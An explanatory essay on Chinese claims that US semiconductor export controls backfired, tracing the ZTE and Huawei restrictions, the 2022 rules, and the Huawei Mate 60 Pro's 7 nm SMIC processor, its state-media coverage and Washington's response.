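# Chinese claims that US chip controls backfired, from Huawei's Mate 60 to DeepSeek and after

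## The US controls and how China described them before August 2023

Since 2018 the United States has restricted the chips, chip-design software and chipmaking machines that Chinese organisations may buy. In August 2023 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory. Chinese state media and commentators presented the phone as proof that the restrictions had failed, and in January 2025 they made the same argument about R1, an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The vindication story is this argument that a Chinese technical success proves US controls have failed. Many who make this argument also make the stronger backfire claim, that the controls helped China by forcing it to build its own supply chain or use chips more efficiently.

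Judging either claim requires knowing what the controls covered and what US officials wanted from them. Those aims changed considerably between 2018 and 2022, so a phone that is evidence against one control's effectiveness may be irrelevant to another's.

### Chips and the machines that print them

A chip is a sliver of silicon carrying transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Logic chips calculate and memory chips store data. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 14 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, though a smaller one means denser and more efficient transistors. "Advanced" has no fixed meaning, but in 2022 the US government set its threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm, and most people in the industry would put it near there.

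The hardest step in making such a chip is lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the pattern becomes the circuit. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship one to China. Chinese factories own DUV machines, which can print finer patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer of the chips work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced its first 7 nm chips this way. A factory without EUV can therefore make 7 nm chips, but at high cost, and each step beyond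 7 nm is harder.

China's own lithography machines were much further behind. The best one at a Chinese exhibition of achievements from 2011 to 2015 printed at 90 nm, about the level of the 2004 Pentium 4 processor, according to *35 Key Stranglehold Technologies*, a Chinese summary of newspaper articles translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

AI made all this matter more. Building a model (training) and running it for users (inference) both consist mostly of enormous numbers of simple multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of that year, can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, so one chip would have needed about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. A thousand chips could in principle finish in twelve days, but in practice they spend much of their time waiting for each other's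 results, so the links between chips matter as well as the chips. Later models have taken tens to hundreds of times as much computation. A developer with older chips can do the same arithmetic, but needs many more of them and much more electricity.

### From ZTE to the October 2022 rules

A Chinese company that wanted advanced chips could buy them finished, pay a foreign foundry (a contract chip factory) to make its own designs, or have them made in China on imported machines. Between 2018 and 2022 the US government obstructed each of these routes in turn.

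In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment with 75,000 employees, agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping telecoms equipment to Iran and North Korea. US officials held a ban on its purchases of American goods in reserve. On 15 April 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, activated the ban because ZTE had paid full bonuses to employees it had promised to discipline. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) called this a regulatory action unrelated to trade disputes. The ban covered everything from Qualcomm's chips to Google's mobile operating system, as Kelleher explained in *ZTE, Trump, and China* (2018), and ZTE could not survive without them. In early May the company announced that its major operations had ceased, according to the law firm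 Thompson Hine (2018).

Donald Trump then said that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, were working to get ZTE back into business. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), the settlement was meant to change ZTE's behaviour. By that measure the ban worked quickly, and it is odd to count it among the controls that "failed to stop China", since it was not designed to do that. People in China concluded that one order from a US agency could shut down a company with $17 billion in annual revenue within weeks.

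BIS next put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, about half of them in China, on the Entity List from 16 May 2019. Organisations on this list need a licence to receive US goods, software or technology, and BIS would presume that applications to supply Huawei should be refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and obstructing the investigation. Officials wanted to review exports to Huawei before they happened and to block those that might harm US security. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2019) warned, without claiming any victory, of economic harm to its American suppliers and to tens of thousands of American jobs.

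The listing did not stop Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, from designing chips with American software and having foreign foundries make them on American equipment. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended its rules to those foreign-made chips. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), which announced the change, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort", which he said still depended on US technology. Foundries had 120 days, until 14 September, to ship what they had already started. In August the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) announced a wider rule covering any foreign chip made with US technology, whether or not Huawei had designed it. The aim was now to keep one company from getting advanced chips anywhere in the world.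 A Huawei phone with an advanced chip is therefore evidence about how well this rule worked, which it could not be for the ZTE ban. But the rule worked through foundries that depended on US equipment, and it could not stop Huawei from looking for one willing to ignore it.

The US rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole and required licences to export high-performance AI chips there. They also required licences to supply equipment to factories in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nm or below, or NAND (storage memory) with 128 layers or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial of licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and judge those for foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans, including engineers already working in Chinese plants, needed a licence to give such factories any help. BIS's *Commerce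 Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the rules by citing the use of advanced chips in Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance.

Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had given a broader justification in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He added that the controls on Russia had shown that such measures could impose costs on adversaries as well as prevent transfers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that BIS officials repeated his phrase about the lead when they briefed the public on the October rules, so it is fair to read it as part of the rules' purpose. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls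 in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists more specific goals: cut off China's access to the best AI chips, stop it from making its own, and stop it from making the machines that make them.

These aims imply very different tests of whether the controls worked. Sullivan's aim is met if the American lead grows, even if China improves every year. A single 7 nm chip from a Chinese factory, however, would show that the controls had failed to prevent China from making one, as some people expected them to. The test closest to the official justification is whether the Chinese military has fewer good chips than it would have had without the controls, but there is little public evidence on this.

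### Containment, chokepoints and self-reliance

Some of the terms Chinese officials used for these events predate the controls. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials that China could not buy the core technologies that mattered most for its economy and security. A 2016 strategy described some of these technologies as controlled by others and set 2020 as the date for building national programmes in high-end chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies*. The term self-reliance (自立自强), meaning the goal of controlling key technologies at home, comes from this line of policy. Beijing was already pursuing that goal when the American rules made it more urgent.

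A chokepoint technology (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") is a foreign-controlled input whose loss would halt a Chinese industry. The phrase became common after the ZTE ban. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, ran articles on 35 such technologies, starting with lithography. According to CSET, which studied the series, part of the problem was that Chinese firms often bought foreign components because they did not trust the quality of domestic ones. In April 2019, weeks before Huawei's listing, the state science foundation opened an emergency research project on chokepoints. Funding was small (about $35,000 for the lead study), but the findings reached Vice Premier Liu He, according to Laha's *Chokepoint Consortium* (2023). Xi told scientists in September 2020, the month Huawei's foundry supply ran out, that China relied on imports for some critical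 devices, components and raw materials. By 2023 a list of specific weaknesses had become a general call to replace imported technology, according to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024).

Chinese officials usually call the restrictions containment and suppression (遏制 and 打压), and both words are accusations about motive. "Containment" recalls American policy towards the Soviet Union, and anyone who uses it is claiming that Washington wants to hold back China's development as a whole, whatever it says about weapons. Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead gave that claim some support. Xi mostly left such blunt language to others until March 2023, when he told business representatives that Western countries led by the United States were practising all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. An AFP report in the Pakistani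 newspaper Dawn called this a rare direct criticism.

In the rest of his sentence, Xi said this pressure had brought unprecedented severe challenges to China's development, and he urged private companies to innovate in response. So five months before the Mate 60 Pro, China's leader was describing the controls as seriously harmful and did not say that they had failed. His description echoes a lesson Chinese schoolchildren learn about the nineteenth century, that the backward will be beaten (落后就要挨打). Zhang, Yu and Jian (2025), in *当前技术民族主义网络传播的话语表征、社会影响与价值引领*, a study of technological nationalism on the Chinese internet, argue that the sanctions revived this memory and that pride and anxiety about technology have coexisted since. A Chinese chip was therefore bound to mean more in China than a comparable product would elsewhere.

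### Who speaks for China

Foreign reports often attribute all of these statements to "China" or "Beijing", which hides large differences in authority. Xi's speeches and formal party documents carry the most authority. Foreign and commerce ministry spokespeople state the government's position on the record, usually in wording their ministries have settled beforehand. The commerce ministry is responsible for countermeasures to US export rules.

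*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Its editorials, and commentaries under certain recurring pen names, give a considered party line, while its ordinary news items and guest columns carry much less authority. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the official account of what leaders said and did. The state broadcaster, CCTV, runs an account called Yuyuan Tantian on Weibo, China's main microblogging platform. It comments on relations with Washington in a less formal, sharper tone, at times with details that seem to come from officials. The account is useful for sending signals because a ministry can let a post stand or ignore it.

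*China Daily* is an English-language paper for foreign readers under the party's propaganda department, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese readers are told. *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to *People's Daily*, is more combative and often goes further than official policy. Foreign journalists quote it heavily because it is vivid and in English, which makes Chinese officials sound angrier than they are. CGTN, CCTV's international arm, also publishes outside contributors. A column there by Lamb (2022) attributed the US security strategy to a "Cold War mentality" and carried a note that the views were the writer's own.

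Nationalist bloggers, academics and company bosses speak for themselves, within limits that censors set. If a post stays online, officials tolerate it, though some officials clearly find the boasting a nuisance. Zhang and colleagues, who worked under an Education Ministry grant, complain of accounts that splice news to claim world firsts and of headlines about Americans panicking over Chinese technology, which they say US politicians then cite as grounds for more restrictions. They think the trend does more harm than good and recommend that platforms throttle or delete the worst of it. There is disagreement within state media too. Liu Yadong, editor-in-chief of *Science and Technology Daily* when it ran the chokepoint series, set off a fierce public argument by saying that Chinese science was much further behind than propaganda suggested, as China Policy's *Don't believe the hype* recounted.

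These speakers' statements are not direct evidence of what leaders believe. Public statements are meant to keep up morale at home and influence negotiators abroad, and a government that feared the controls would have good reason to call them useless. Budgets, purchases and requests for relief from the controls are better evidence, where available.

### Four claims inside one story

People who say the controls backfired tend to treat four claims as one: that the controls did not stop China, that they made China stronger, that they hurt American firms, and that China's success is inevitable, so Washington should give up. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

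Showing that the controls did not stop China would require a chip that exceeds their limits, made in quantity at a bearable cost and without stockpiled or smuggled foreign inputs. One working product shows only that such a chip is possible. CSIS reports that Huawei later used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about two million chiplets for its Ascend AI processors. An Ascend processor containing those chiplets is evidence of weak enforcement, but little evidence of what Chinese factories can make. If the controls had Sullivan's aim, showing that they failed would also require showing that the American lead had shrunk.

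The backfire claim is harder to establish because it compares China with how it would have developed without the controls, which nobody can observe. Large chip subsidies after 2019 are not enough evidence, given the plans of 2006 and 2016. A change that those plans had failed to bring about would be better evidence, and buying habits are the obvious candidate. If Chinese companies preferred foreign parts because they distrusted local ones, a ban would give Chinese suppliers customers and experience that years of official urging had not. But CSIS, which is sympathetic to the idea that the controls spurred Chinese self-sufficiency, also records price spikes and job cuts in China's chip industry after the first rounds. The claim is also hard to reconcile with any Chinese demand that Washington lift the controls, though a leader might expect long-run gains and still want the chips now.

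Harm to American firms is the easiest of the four to measure, by comparing their sales in China before and after each rule and looking at what they then spent on research. CSIS says US and allied chip and equipment makers lost substantial revenue. Huawei argued on the first day that the controls would hurt American firms, and this is probably the strongest point on the Chinese side. But US officials expected some losses. Lost sales would show that the policy had failed only if they weakened American companies enough to shrink the lead the controls were meant to protect.

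The claim of inevitability combines a forecast with a piece of advice. A steady narrowing of the gap in chip quality and total computing power, along with some route to machines as good as EUV, would support the forecast. Zhang and colleagues consider it a mistake to take China's rise for granted, one common among young people who never knew the country poor and who underestimate how difficult the technology is. Even if China is certain to make the best chips eventually, the advice does not follow. The controls may still have been worthwhile for Washington, depending on what AI systems can do in the years before then and who has the chips to run them.

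## The Mate 60 Pro, August to September 2023

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale in its online store on Tuesday 29 August 2023 for 6,999 yuan (about $960), without a press conference or advertising. Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, was in China that day. Her department writes and enforces the chip controls, and many people saw her trip as an attempt to ease trade tensions. The phone sold out within an hour, according to a Shanghai newspaper cited in Global Times' *Netizens excited over Huawei’s latest Mate60 series* (2023).

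Huawei told customers about the phone's satellite calls, operating system and AI model, but not its processor. Since 2020 the controls had kept Huawei from buying 5G chips, and it had made its few 5G phones with chips it already had. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 and in early 2023 hoped to sell 30 million, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. Buyers of the new phone posted download speeds above 500 megabits a second, which is typical of 5G. An analyst quoted in VOA's *Huawei Phone Kicks Off Debate About US Chip Restrictions* pointed out that a 4G phone can reach such speeds by combining several channels.

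### How state media covered the phone

On 30 August Global Times published a news report and an editorial that went much further. In the report, Chinese internet users called the phone the "best souvenir" for Raimondo. Some compared the timing with 2011, when China first flew its J-20 fighter during a visit by the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates. The industry people interviewed for the report were cautious. One said that if Huawei really had found a way to make chips under sanctions, it would be a win for China's chip industry.

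The editorial left out the "if" and said Huawei's return after three years of forced silence was enough to prove that the US's "extreme suppression has failed", and that it foreshadowed how the whole technology war would end. The quotation comes from a Bloomberg story on the South African site TechCentral. Huawei had not yet confirmed anything about the chip, and outside engineers identified its maker five days later.

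The editorial is less triumphant elsewhere. The writers called Huawei the Chinese company that US rules had hurt most and accepted that the United States was ahead in advanced technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Huawei 'Surprise Launch' Smartphone*. They ended by saying China would welcome an easing of the curbs and a return to earlier trade arrangements. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the curbs had already failed, though a newspaper can boast of their failure and still want them eased.

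*China Daily*, which writes for foreigners, was more cautious at first. On 1 September, Zhang's column *Domestic tech powers latest Huawei phone* (2023) said the phone gave Chinese companies hope of getting through the sanctions. The paper's main comment came four days later in an editorial, *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (China Daily, 2023). It says it "may be too early" to treat the phone as proof that China can keep making high-end products under sanctions, and allows that the processor might be an old one made by TSMC. It attributes the view that the sanctions hurt American companies to "many". The last line, which could easily be all that foreign readers take away, calls the sanctions "self-harming" if Huawei has in fact overcome the hurdles.

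On the same day, *China Daily* published a page of readers' comments, *Readers* (2023), under a headline that called Huawei's return a victory over US sanctions. One reader suggested giving Raimondo the phone as a parting gift. A foreign journalist could therefore have quoted the paper that day as either doubtful or jubilant.

By 12 September engineers had taken the phone apart, and China Daily's editors had changed their tone. *US cannot deprive China of right to development* (2023) warned Washington to expect more such shocks if it kept trying to block China's progress, but also conceded that the chip "still lags a generation behind" the 5 nm chips common in American products. The *Global Times* editorial of 6 September, as quoted by The Washington Times (2023), made no comparable admission and advised Americans to take apart their ideas about Chinese innovation as well as the phone.

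Chinese commentators soon cited American worry as evidence. In the Hong Kong newspaper *Ta Kung Pao*, Yu (2023), in *Has the US Technological Iron Curtain Become a Lead Balloon?*, quoted a *Washington Post* report of hushed concern in Washington that the sanctions had failed. Xie, in *China, the US and the dangers of a war of words*, placed the phone in a larger official Chinese story of American decline, which Washington answers with its own story of Chinese decline. The phone fit the Chinese story easily because Huawei had said almost nothing about it, leaving others free to interpret it.

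### Raimondo as "brand ambassador"

The jokes about Raimondo spread further than the editorials. By 31 August a Weibo account affiliated with a state television station had posted a photograph of her with a watermark saying it was taken with a Mate 60 Pro. The topic drew more than 200 million views. Within days people were sharing fake advertisements that showed her holding the phone, with the caption "I am Raimondo, this time I endorse Huawei".

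CCTV then posted the doctored pictures on its own social media accounts, which gave them a degree of official approval. The Independent's *China uses bizarre memes of US commerce boss to plug new phone* describes an altered video that CCTV also posted, in which Raimondo says that no commerce secretary has been tougher on China and then appears in faked pictures with the phone. The joke is a short version of the backfire claim, since it makes the official in charge of the controls Huawei's best saleswoman. It reached far more people than any editorial, and it needed no explanation of how the controls had helped.

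The campaign's slogan was "far ahead" (遥遥领先). Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, had used the phrase 14 times in a 2020 presentation to compare Huawei with its rivals. In September 2023 the company used it as an advertising hashtag, according to Global Voices (2023), a site that follows online media around the world. Enthusiasts posted videos of the phone being used to photograph the moon and crack nuts. After a user found that a picture of a payment scanner made the phone open its payment page, sceptics joked that Huawei was "far ahead" in surveillance.

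Some of this enthusiasm was organised. Accounts on X, which China blocks, posted identical messages claiming that every component was "100% developed/made by China", with the same video of a man taking the phone apart. VOA's *China's Propaganda Victory Over US Sanctions* treats the matching posts as signs of a government campaign. The US government funds VOA, but identical wording posted at the same time is hard to explain otherwise.

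It is less certain that Chinese platforms also hid criticism. Global Voices mentions allegations that they did, with one example: a Xiaohongshu user who was locked out of his account for a month after complaining that the phone overheated. It also describes a censored report that police software could extract data from more than 300 apps on the phone in three steps. These cases are plausible, given how Chinese platforms work, but they are too few to show a general order to protect the phone's reputation. The article also says Huawei commissioned the engineers who took the phone apart, which is a reason for some caution because nothing in the engineers' own announcement supports it.

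### Was the date deliberate?

Many Americans were sure that the timing of the launch was deliberate. Representative Darrell Issa told Raimondo three weeks after the launch that the Chinese had chosen her as a symbol of their accomplishment, and that this "wasn't an accident". Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed with him. *Global Times* editorial writers avoided the question, saying the launch carried deep meaning for Chinese internet users "regardless of Huawei's intentions".

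Industry observers told *Global Times* that Huawei had planned to present the phone in mid-to-late September. Global Voices gives the date as 25 September, the second anniversary of Huawei finance chief Meng Wanzhou's return to China after a long extradition case in Canada. So Huawei brought the sale forward by about four weeks. The observers said this was because Apple was due to announce a new iPhone on 12 September.

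Competition with Apple explains an early sale, but any day in the first week of September would have served as well, and a company racing a rival would normally advertise. Huawei's silence about the processor may have been for legal reasons. CSIS thinks that SMIC, which made the chip, broke US rules by supplying Huawei, since those rules cover foreign chips made with American equipment. Naming SMIC in a press release would have come close to admitting a violation. Someone most likely chose the day with Raimondo in mind, but no public evidence shows whether it was Huawei or an official.

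### What the engineers found

TechInsights, an Ottawa company that takes electronic products apart and sells the analysis, had a Mate 60 Pro less than a week after it went on sale. The Express Tribune's *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), a Reuters story, dates the findings to 4 September. The engineers stripped the epoxy from the processor to expose the die, the bare piece of silicon. It measured 107 square millimetres, compared with 105 for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the cut-off.

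TechInsights then measured the distances between the chip's features. A transistor in such a chip is a thin upright fin of silicon with a gate across it that switches the current. The distances between fins, between gates and between the lowest metal wires show which generation of process produced the chip. They were smaller than in the 14 nm process of SMIC, the Shanghai company that is China's largest contract chipmaker, and larger than in known 5 nm processes, so TechInsights concluded that this was a 7 nm chip. Certain features of the die were also typical of SMIC. Huawei's HiSilicon had therefore designed the processor, the Kirin 9000s, and SMIC had made it, so it was not a leftover TSMC chip. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* calls the process N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process.

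SMIC had already sold simpler 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022 at the latest, and CSIS reports that work on N+2 was under way by early 2020. Apple and Huawei were already selling phones with 7 nm processors made by TSMC in late 2018. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, Dan Hutcheson, TechInsights' vice chair, says the Kirin 9000s is two to two and a half generations behind the newest Apple and Samsung processors. He was nonetheless surprised by how many people had thought it impossible to make a 7 nm chip without EUV machines, and wrote, "It's absolutely possible!"

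### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The closest spacing that a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The theoretical limit is half the wavelength divided by the aperture. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nm. The finest wires in a 7 nm process are only about 40 nm apart, so an EUV machine can print them in one exposure but a DUV machine cannot, however good its operators are.

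Multiple patterning gets round this limit by splitting one dense pattern into several sparse ones. In the simplest version, the factory coats the wafer with light-sensitive material, prints every second line at a spacing of 80 nm, and etches those lines into a protective layer. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the second pattern by 40 nm to print the missing lines in the gaps, and etches a second time, leaving lines 40 nm apart. The second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of its intended place, or some lines will touch and short the circuit.

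One version, for long parallel lines, avoids most of this alignment problem. The factory prints a line, deposits a thin film on both its sides, and removes the line. This leaves two thin walls, which guide the etching. Repeating the process gives four. But this only produces regular stripes, which the factory needs further exposures to cut to the right lengths.

Each pass adds to the cost because it needs its own patterned plate and time on a very expensive machine, followed by more etching, cleaning and inspection. Hutcheson (2023) cites an estimate by his colleague Scotten Jones that EUV saved TSMC eight patterned layers when it moved to an improved 7 nm process, though an EUV machine costs two to three times as much as a DUV one. Errors also compound from one pass to the next. Eight extra passes spoil about 8% of the chips if each pass spoils 1%, and about a third if each spoils 5%.

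Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield was about 50%, while TSMC's first 7 nm process, which also did not use EUV, had already reached 76% in 2017. The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working chips on it. CSIS assumes that a wafer costs $10,000, which is what Apple paid TSMC at 7 nm, and holds 550 Huawei chips.

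| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (SMIC, 2023) | 275 | $36 |
| 76% (TSMC, 2017) | 418 | $24 |
| 90% (a mature process) | 495 | $20 |

At $10,000 a wafer, a chip made at a 50% yield costs 80% more than one made at 90%, but the difference is $16 on a phone that sells for $960. SMIC's wafers probably cost more than that, since Kirk Yang, a technology analyst quoted by Lim (2023) in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, thinks older equipment could make production two or three times slower. Even at $20,000 a wafer and a 50% yield, the chip would cost $73. Yang thinks Huawei was probably losing money on every chip, but on these figures an expensive phone could absorb the loss. CSIS calculates that $4.2 billion a year would buy all the 7 nm wafers SMIC eventually planned to make.

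Low yield limits the number of phones Huawei can make more than it affects their price. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process 35,000 advanced wafers a month and used about a third of them for 7 nm. At a 50% yield, that would make about 38 million phone processors a year. SMIC could supply the roughly 20 million phones with the new chip that Huawei expected to sell in 2023, but it would need more machines or a better yield to supply the up to 60 million expected in 2024.

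Yields are much lower for AI chips because they are far larger. If defects fall on the wafer at random, doubling a chip's area squares its yield, so a process that yields 50% at one size yields 25% at twice that size and 6% at four times. Nvidia's A100 has nearly eight times the area of the Kirin 9000s, so about one in 200 chips of that size made on SMIC's 2023 process would have been flawless. Designers build in spare circuits and switch off broken ones, so the real loss is smaller, but CSIS's suggestion that SMIC might make 10 million AI chips a year "even at low yields" looks optimistic.

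Huawei was nevertheless returning to that market too. Two days before the phone went on sale, the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company also on the Entity List, announced that Huawei's AI processors now matched the A100. CSIS considers this more important news than the phone, which got most of the attention that week. It points out that a year earlier, Chinese university researchers had found Huawei's chips inferior on nearly every measure.

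### Foreign parts and foreign machines

The claim that every component was Chinese is false. TechInsights also found working memory and storage chips from SK Hynix of South Korea in the phone. SK Hynix said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the sanctions and was investigating. Huawei may have bought the chips before the ban took full effect, or a third party may have resold them. VOA rated the "100%" message partly true because the phone had 5G and passed the threshold the US had set, but neither point shows that all the components were Chinese.

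Koc and Hawkins (2024) report in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC made the processor with equipment from ASML and two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Some of their sources said SMIC had bought the American machines before the United States banned such sales in October 2022. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese equipment companies together could make less than a tenth of the types of machine a 7 nm factory needs. CSIS also thinks HiSilicon most likely designed the chip with pirated American software.

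Much of this was legal when it happened. When the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Almost no machine fits that description, because the same equipment also makes 14 nm chips, and exporters who said so in their applications often got licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers, and 113 worth $61 billion for Huawei's.

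Later gaps in the controls came from timing. Japan's controls on chipmaking machines began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nearly a year after the American rules, and Chinese buyers used the delay to buy equipment. China imported $3.2 billion of equipment from the Netherlands in the first eight months of 2023, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to a US congressional commission's findings summarised by DW (2023).

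### The phone and the four claims

The phone supports the claim that the controls did not stop China. Washington had wanted to keep Huawei from getting advanced chips anywhere and to keep SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nm. According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules also aimed to push Chinese factories back to before 14 nm by depriving them of spare parts and service. Instead SMIC improved. CSIS distinguishes the claim that the controls have not had all their intended effects from the claim that they are useless, and the phone supports only the first. SMIC made the chip on stockpiled foreign machines, so the chip is weak evidence of what China could do with the controls fully in place.

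The result was mixed when judged against Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead. CSIS judges that the gap between the best Chinese factory and the world's best had narrowed. But Huawei's phones, which were at the leading edge in 2018 because TSMC made their processors, were now two generations behind. The factory comparison is better for judging what Chinese factories can make, and the phone comparison is better for judging what Chinese companies can use.

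The best evidence for the backfire claim is the partnership between HiSilicon and SMIC. HiSilicon used to send its best designs to Taiwan, and the controls gave SMIC a demanding customer, which years of industrial policy had not done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the phone "shows what incentives U.S. controls have created" for Chinese firms to work together. But SMIC was selling 14 nm chips in 2019 and working on N+2 by early 2020, before the United States put it on the Entity List. It would therefore have reached 7 nm eventually anyway, and probably sooner with EUV machines. CSIS's sources say ASML was ready to ship these machines to China when the Dutch government stopped it. *Backfire* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues more broadly that Huawei is now more innovative than before the controls. This compares Huawei with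 its own past, and five years of heavy research spending might have made it more innovative even without the controls.

The phone is weak evidence about whether the controls harmed American companies. Applied Materials and Lam had lost business and withdrawn staff from China, while Dutch and Japanese engineers went on servicing machines there. One of CSIS's sources described Japanese firms as "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue". The American losses came from the 2022 rules and would have happened without the phone. Hutcheson worries about a slower effect, in which lost sales leave leading companies with less money for research and their competitors catch up.

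*Global Times*'s forecast of the war's "final outcome" has the least support. TechInsights found a chip at about the last generation that can be made comfortably without EUV, and CSIS notes that no major international chipmaker has mass-produced 5 nm chips without it. In January 2024, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Bloomberg that "the yield is going to kill you" in any attempt to go further. SMIC did go further, though slowly. According to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, a later Huawei phone chip was near the limit of what DUV machines can do.

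### The reaction in Washington

The Biden administration at first declined to comment, with Sullivan saying on 5 September that he would wait until the government knew more about the chip's "character and composition". CSIS found it unsettling that officials seemed so surprised, since Chinese executives had been publicly discussing a Huawei phone with a 7 nm SMIC chip in July.

On 6 September Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, called for an end to all US technology exports to Huawei and SMIC, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Eight days later he and nine Republican colleagues wrote to the head of BIS. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they asked for "full blocking sanctions" on both companies, which would cut them off from the American financial system as well as American technology. They also asked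 the department to revoke all the companies' existing licences and bring criminal charges against their executives.

Senator Marco Rubio wrote to Raimondo on the same day. He agreed with *Global Times* that the controls had failed to stop Huawei, but concluded that Washington should make them stricter. He argued that Huawei had been "on the ropes" until the Commerce Department let companies such as Qualcomm and Intel sell it less advanced chips. McCaul and Gallagher (2023), by contrast, wrote to Sullivan on 6 October that export controls "are not failing national security", and blamed the officials who write the rules and grant the licences.

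Raimondo told a U.S. House of Representatives committee on 19 September that she had been "upset" by the announcement, and that the only good news was the lack of evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". According to figures CSIS published soon afterwards, SMIC was already making millions of them, though far more slowly than TSMC. Her statement is doubtful if "scale" means enough chips for phones alone, but fair if it also includes enough for a large AI industry. On 4 October she told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and said, "We need different tools." The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt* adds that she asked for more money for enforcement and pointed to a stalled bill that would widen her department's powers.

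Some people at the time expected the celebration to invite tighter rules. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, found it strange that Huawei would risk harsher sanctions on itself and SMIC for patriotic sales. Rubio's letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is the clearest evidence for this view (Rubio, 2023). He cited the state media coverage and the pictures of her as a Huawei saleswoman, and said that the party had used her trip to embarrass the United States.

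The other evidence suggests that the United States was responding to the chip itself. The ten House members did not mention the memes, and relied on reports of what was inside the phone. They had been asking for stricter rules for more than two years. An American chip industry group was lobbying against new restrictions in July, and *Global Times* noted the day after the launch that Washington was considering more. TechInsights would have opened the phone whatever the Chinese press had written, and Hutcheson's prediction that the result might be "even greater restrictions" rested on the technology. The jokes made it harder for Raimondo, whom Republicans already accused of leniency, to argue for patience. They may have affected the speed and tone of the response, but there is little sign that they changed its direction.

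One US measure can be traced fairly directly to the Kirin 9000s. In late 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters to American suppliers, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant, according to *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. Many suppliers had already stopped selling to the plant. Entegris, a Massachusetts company that makes filters, gases and chemicals for chip factories, had been shipping under a valid licence, and the letters halted shipments of millions of dollars' worth of its materials and parts to the plant, which had made the Huawei chip.

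## New controls and the first AI talks, October 2023 to December 2024

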